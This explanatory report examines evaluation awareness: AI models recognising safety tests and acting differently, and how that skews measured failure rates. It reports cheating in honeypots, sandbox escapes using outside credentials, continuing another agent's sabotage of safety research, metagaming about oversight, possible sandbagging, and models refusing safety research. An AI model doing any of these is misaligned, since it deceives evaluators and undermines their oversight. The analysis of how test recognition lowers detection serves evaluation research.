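Findings become more useful when someone follows them up. When a finding exposes a gap in its tests, OpenAI checks it and builds static evals to measure the failure rate in the new situation. The medicines company would then need to know what share of its conversations involve that situation. If an auditor found that the assistant approves double doses whenever a user claims to be a vet, the staff could search last year's logs for people who said they were vets. If they found only 40 in two million conversations, the problem would be a small part of the present risk. It would become a large part if a veterinary practice bought the assistant.

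## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to deployment

Even if the medicines company replays a random sample of last month's conversations, so that its test items match real use as closely as possible, the results may not hold for patients, because the assistant may recognise the test and answer differently. This problem is especially likely in the harmful half of the suite. Real patients wrote the questions about paracetamol, but staff invented the requests about poisoning, which are easier to recognise as tests because few people who plan to sedate a flatmate would explain the plan in one clear sentence.

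### How often and how much

Evaluation awareness distorts a score only if the model recognises the test and also acts differently because of it. If suspicion of a test changes the failure rate by the same amount wherever it occurs, then

test failure rate − deployment failure rate = (r₁ − r₂) × (f₁ − f₂),

where r₁ is the share of test items that the model takes for a test, r₂ is the share of real requests that it takes for a test, f₁ is its failure rate when it suspects a test, and f₂ is its failure rate when it doesn't.

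Suppose assistant X recognises 80 per cent of the test items as tests but fails on 4 per cent of questions whether or not it recognises them, so its test score is accurate. Assistant Y recognises only 40 per cent of the items, never fails on those, and fails on 6 per cent of the rest. Y's overall failure rate on the test is 3.6 per cent, which makes it look slightly safer than X, but if it never suspects a test in real use, it fails patients 6 per cent of the time. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls X's consistency "evaluation invariance".

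Capability tests are less affected than propensity tests when a model knows it is being tested. A model that solves a hacking puzzle can solve it, whether or not it knew the puzzle was a test. Only a poor result is in doubt, since the model may have underperformed on purpose. In a propensity test, both good and bad results are in doubt.

### Spoken and unspoken recognition

The easiest way to measure test recognition is to count how often a model's output mentions that it may be in a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that such mentions were more frequent in Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, than in any other recent Claude model. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

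Counts of how often a model mentions being tested can include suspicion that would be useful in deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a language model to judge how often the model Beam mentioned a test. The rate on most safety tests was similar to the rate on deployment prompts, but it was higher on jailbreak tests. In those tests, Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which a well-defended model should also notice when the attacker is real.

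A model can also recognise a test without saying so, so a low count of such statements is weak evidence that it hasn't. An alternative is to ask the model to tell tests from deployment data. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls the ability to do this "prompted evaluation awareness". This measure probably overstates the problem, because a model that can tell the two apart when asked may never consider the question unprompted.

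Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on six models and checkpoints all had an AUROC above 0.7. This means each probe would rate a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But a model whose activations clearly distinguished the two kinds of prompt did not necessarily mention the test or change its output much.

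A probe might also respond to the length or layout of test prompts, which would not show that the model regards them as tests. Interventions help to rule this out. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an experiment that altered the signal at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once. The model's ability to distinguish tests from deployment fell from 0.676 to 0.552 on the same scale, while a random alteration of the same form had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use the signal, although its original score of 0.676 was not strong.

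### Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 covers both whether the model recognises that it is being tested and whether this affects what it does. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness, and 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

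Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43 per cent of its transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The share of tests that Mythos 5.2 recognised could be larger than 43 per cent, because a transcript in which it recognised the test and carried on as normal would score 5 or lower.

cheema objects that the system card's wording leaves the prevalence of awareness unclear, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The second objection is more serious. A "concrete choice" could be a decision not to steal a password or a decision to add a polite remark.

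Suppose 2 per cent of the audit transcripts contain misconduct. Without awareness of being tested, the rate could be anywhere from zero, if awareness caused all of that misconduct, to 45 per cent, if awareness prevented misconduct in all of the 43 per cent of transcripts that show it. The true rate is probably far from both extremes, but the awareness score alone can't narrow the range.

Help Net Security reports that in another test, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that the model could solve most of them only by escaping.

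| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for awareness | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |

Mythos 5.2 escaped far less often than Mythos 5.1, and its more frequent awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement well. Opus 5.5 escaped almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, yet its awareness score was only one point above that of Mythos 5.1. This evidence is weak, because the awareness scores come from different scenarios and awareness may affect each model differently.

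### Changing only what the model believes

An experimenter can measure the effect directly by keeping the task the same and changing whether the model thinks it is a test. The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a honeypot, a staged opportunity to cheat, using a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent and Fable 5.1's from 57 to 53 per cent.

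These figures come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. But if Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some runs without the line, the full effect of awareness is larger than 27 points.

The same post suggests that the effect can make progress look greater than it is. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed programming task that nobody had designed as a honeypot, and peralice suspects that in general the two models exploit weak graders about equally. One task is weak evidence for that, though anyone with access to both models could test them on more.

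The wording of the added line matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built for such experiments, which produces a recognisable marker more often when its prompt mentions an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's frequency to almost zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

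Experimenters can also alter a model's activations, which is called steering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing awareness that it was being tested, and in some cases the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in honeypots. In those cases, ordinary test results would have made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was.

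Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences. If the medicines assistant decides that the poisoner is fictional, it may see no harm in naming a dose.

### OpenAI's comparison with real use

The start of this report mentioned OpenAI's finding that models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study behind it, which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026. They matched a test of whether models respect warnings with comparable situations in de-identified logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings more often in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

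In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test. False suspicion is itself a risk, because a model that mistakes a customer's database for part of a test may treat it carelessly.

Hsu and Arnesen conclude that recognising the test mattered less than what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their data, compared with 46.1 per cent overall. A plausible reason is that a warning in a file is also an instruction from somebody other than the user, so a model looking for planted instructions may ignore it.

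The guess may not cause the difference, however, because a clearly worded warning both makes a correct guess more likely and is easier to heed. Even if the guess were the whole cause, a correct guess on every attempt would have raised overall success only to about 61 per cent. That gain of 15 points is less than half of the largest gap between test and production. Some of the remaining gap may come from the matching, which Hsu and Arnesen call approximate. Test writers choose situations that tempt a model to ignore a warning, and the warnings in the Codex logs may have been easier to heed.

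OpenAI also reported that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, but this finding is based on only six models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The gap between test and production scores also differs by up to 27 points from model to model, so one model could beat another by 20 points in the test and still do worse in production.

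No fixed correction would turn the test score into a production rate. Given the gaps between the two in this study, a new model that respects 50 per cent of warnings in the test might respect anywhere from 60 to 87 per cent in production.

The study is part of OpenAI's wider work on metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the scenario's story. A model can metagame without believing it is in a test, for example by reasoning during real work about how someone will check the code. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during some of its capabilities training, and that the increase appeared in capability tests and games as well as alignment tests.

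Metagaming is far more common in tests than in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found it in 62 to 76 per cent of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12 per cent of production traffic. The lowest rate in any group of traditional tests was 0.84 per cent, seven times the production rate. Simulated deployments, which replay real conversations, had a rate much closer to that of production than any group of traditional tests. The study's judges also found metagaming in the simulations less likely to affect the model's decisions.

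The 0.12 per cent is much lower than the rate in the Codex logs, where models suspected a test in at least 4.6 per cent of cases. The figures are not directly comparable, because the studies counted different things and Hsu and Arnesen had selected real situations that resembled a safety test. Suspicion can be frequent in the unusual situations that matter most for safety even when the average over all traffic is low.

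### Making tests harder to recognise

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, evaluators can try to remove the cues that reveal it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a scaffold that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company. The institute built the scaffold on Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework for alignment tests, and found that models considered whether they were being tested much less often than in Petri itself.

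To find out which cues remained, the institute collected anonymous tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them through the scaffold. This let it separate the effect of an artificial environment from that of an unusual task.

| Task | Environment | Can models tell it from real use when asked? |
|---|---|---|
| Real staff task | Simulated | Not reliably |
| Alignment test | Simulated | Yes |

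Models could no longer recognise the test from the simulated environment, but they could recognise it from the task. This will be harder to fix, because the alignment tests give a model an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, and ordinary office work rarely contains anything similar. The medicines company has the same problem, because questions from poisoners would stand out in any realistic set of pharmacy questions.

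The institute found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Opus 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do certain safety research, so the tests showed little about whether they would have sabotaged those tasks.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round of testing with 297 scenarios and four newer models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). None of them sabotaged research unprompted. The automatic judge flagged a few cases, but human reviewers attributed these to errors by the judge. The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused, so their results cover more of the tasks.

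If each scenario counts as one independent trial, no failures in 297 gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the model's failure rate in scenarios like these. All four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from deployment data when asked, and AISI says it can't rule out that awareness of being tested affected their behaviour.

The institute also gave the models unfinished work in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. Such situations may be rare in practice, but the results show differences between models that all scored zero on the main test.

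More realistic tests don't always reveal more misconduct. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. If the agents had been hiding misconduct whenever they recognised a test, greater realism should have raised the sabotage rate. The earlier tests may have pushed the agents into sabotage. Because the researchers changed both the nudges and the environment, the result doesn't show how much realism contributed.

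### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result, like that of a clean search by an auditor agent, depends on d, the probability that the assessment would catch a misaligned model. If a well-behaved model always passes, a clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 − d.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned. If the assessment would catch 90 per cent of misaligned models, a clean result leaves

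(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 per cent. If it would catch only 30 per cent of them, the chance falls only to 7.2 per cent. The transcripts could be equally spotless in both cases.

Models' awareness that they are being tested can by itself greatly reduce an assessment's detection rate. Suppose an assessment catches 90 per cent of misaligned models that don't recognise it as a test and none of those that do. If misaligned models recognise it two times in three, detection falls from 90 to 30 per cent.

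Running more tests helps only if they don't share the clues that let the model recognise them as tests. Ten tests that each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching the model misbehaving would have a 97 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If the model recognises all ten by the same quirk of the scaffold, the other nine add little to the first. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from a second scaffold than from another hundred scenarios in the existing one.

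False alarms make a failed assessment much weaker evidence of misalignment, but they hardly affect the value of a clean result. Suppose that 10 per cent of models are misaligned, and that the assessment catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound models. A model that passes still has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being misaligned. A model that fails has a 67 per cent chance, so a third of the models that failed would be sound.

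If evaluators estimate d by planting known faults in copies of a model, the copies need to be as good at recognising tests as a naturally misaligned model would be. If evaluators train a fault into a copy without also training the copy to behave differently in tests, they will detect the fault too easily and overestimate d.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in its models: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training the current models received, and the alignment assessment. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

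According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic treats the argument from the alignment assessment as weaker than before in the Mythos 5.2 system card, but says that the argument's conclusion had more support than it needed. This is reasonable if the other support is independent of the assessment. Experience with earlier models isn't fully independent, because some of it presumably comes from tests that those models could also have recognised as tests.

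METR raised the problem earlier. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that it was METR's main concern about the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, and that METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" for one central claim, that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

A clean result can therefore support stronger or weaker claims, depending on what else is assumed. The claim "The model did not sabotage research in these 297 scenarios" assumes only that the judge is reliable. "It rarely would in similar work at an AI company" also assumes that the model behaves much the same whether or not it recognises a test, and that the scenarios cover the work. "The model is not misaligned" assumes that the test has a high probability of detecting even kinds of misalignment that nobody has described yet, and no published test gives an estimate of that probability.

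### Checking tests against incidents

OpenAI has also turned failures seen in use into adversarial tests, after incidents with a long-running model led it to pause the model's internal deployment. It says that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Safety suites need this kind of validation, but OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement the tests predicted. Tests built from past incidents are also better at catching repeats than new kinds of failure.

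Incidents can also change a conclusion. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The revision shows that Anthropic will act on evidence from outside its planned tests, though a change between two verbal ratings is hard to check.

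The medicines company can do better than this for ordinary dosing questions, because failures are frequent enough to count. Its pharmacists could mark a random sample of answers that real patients received and compare the failure rate with the test's. If the rate is 4 per cent in the test and 6 per cent in real use, samples of 200 answers each would give a margin of error of ± 4.3 points on the difference, too wide to tell whether the rates really differ. With 2,000 answers each, the margin would be about ± 1.3 points, and the company would know that its test understated the failure rate. Poisonings are too rare to check this way, so the company would have to investigate each one that came to light and check whether its suite contained a similar case.
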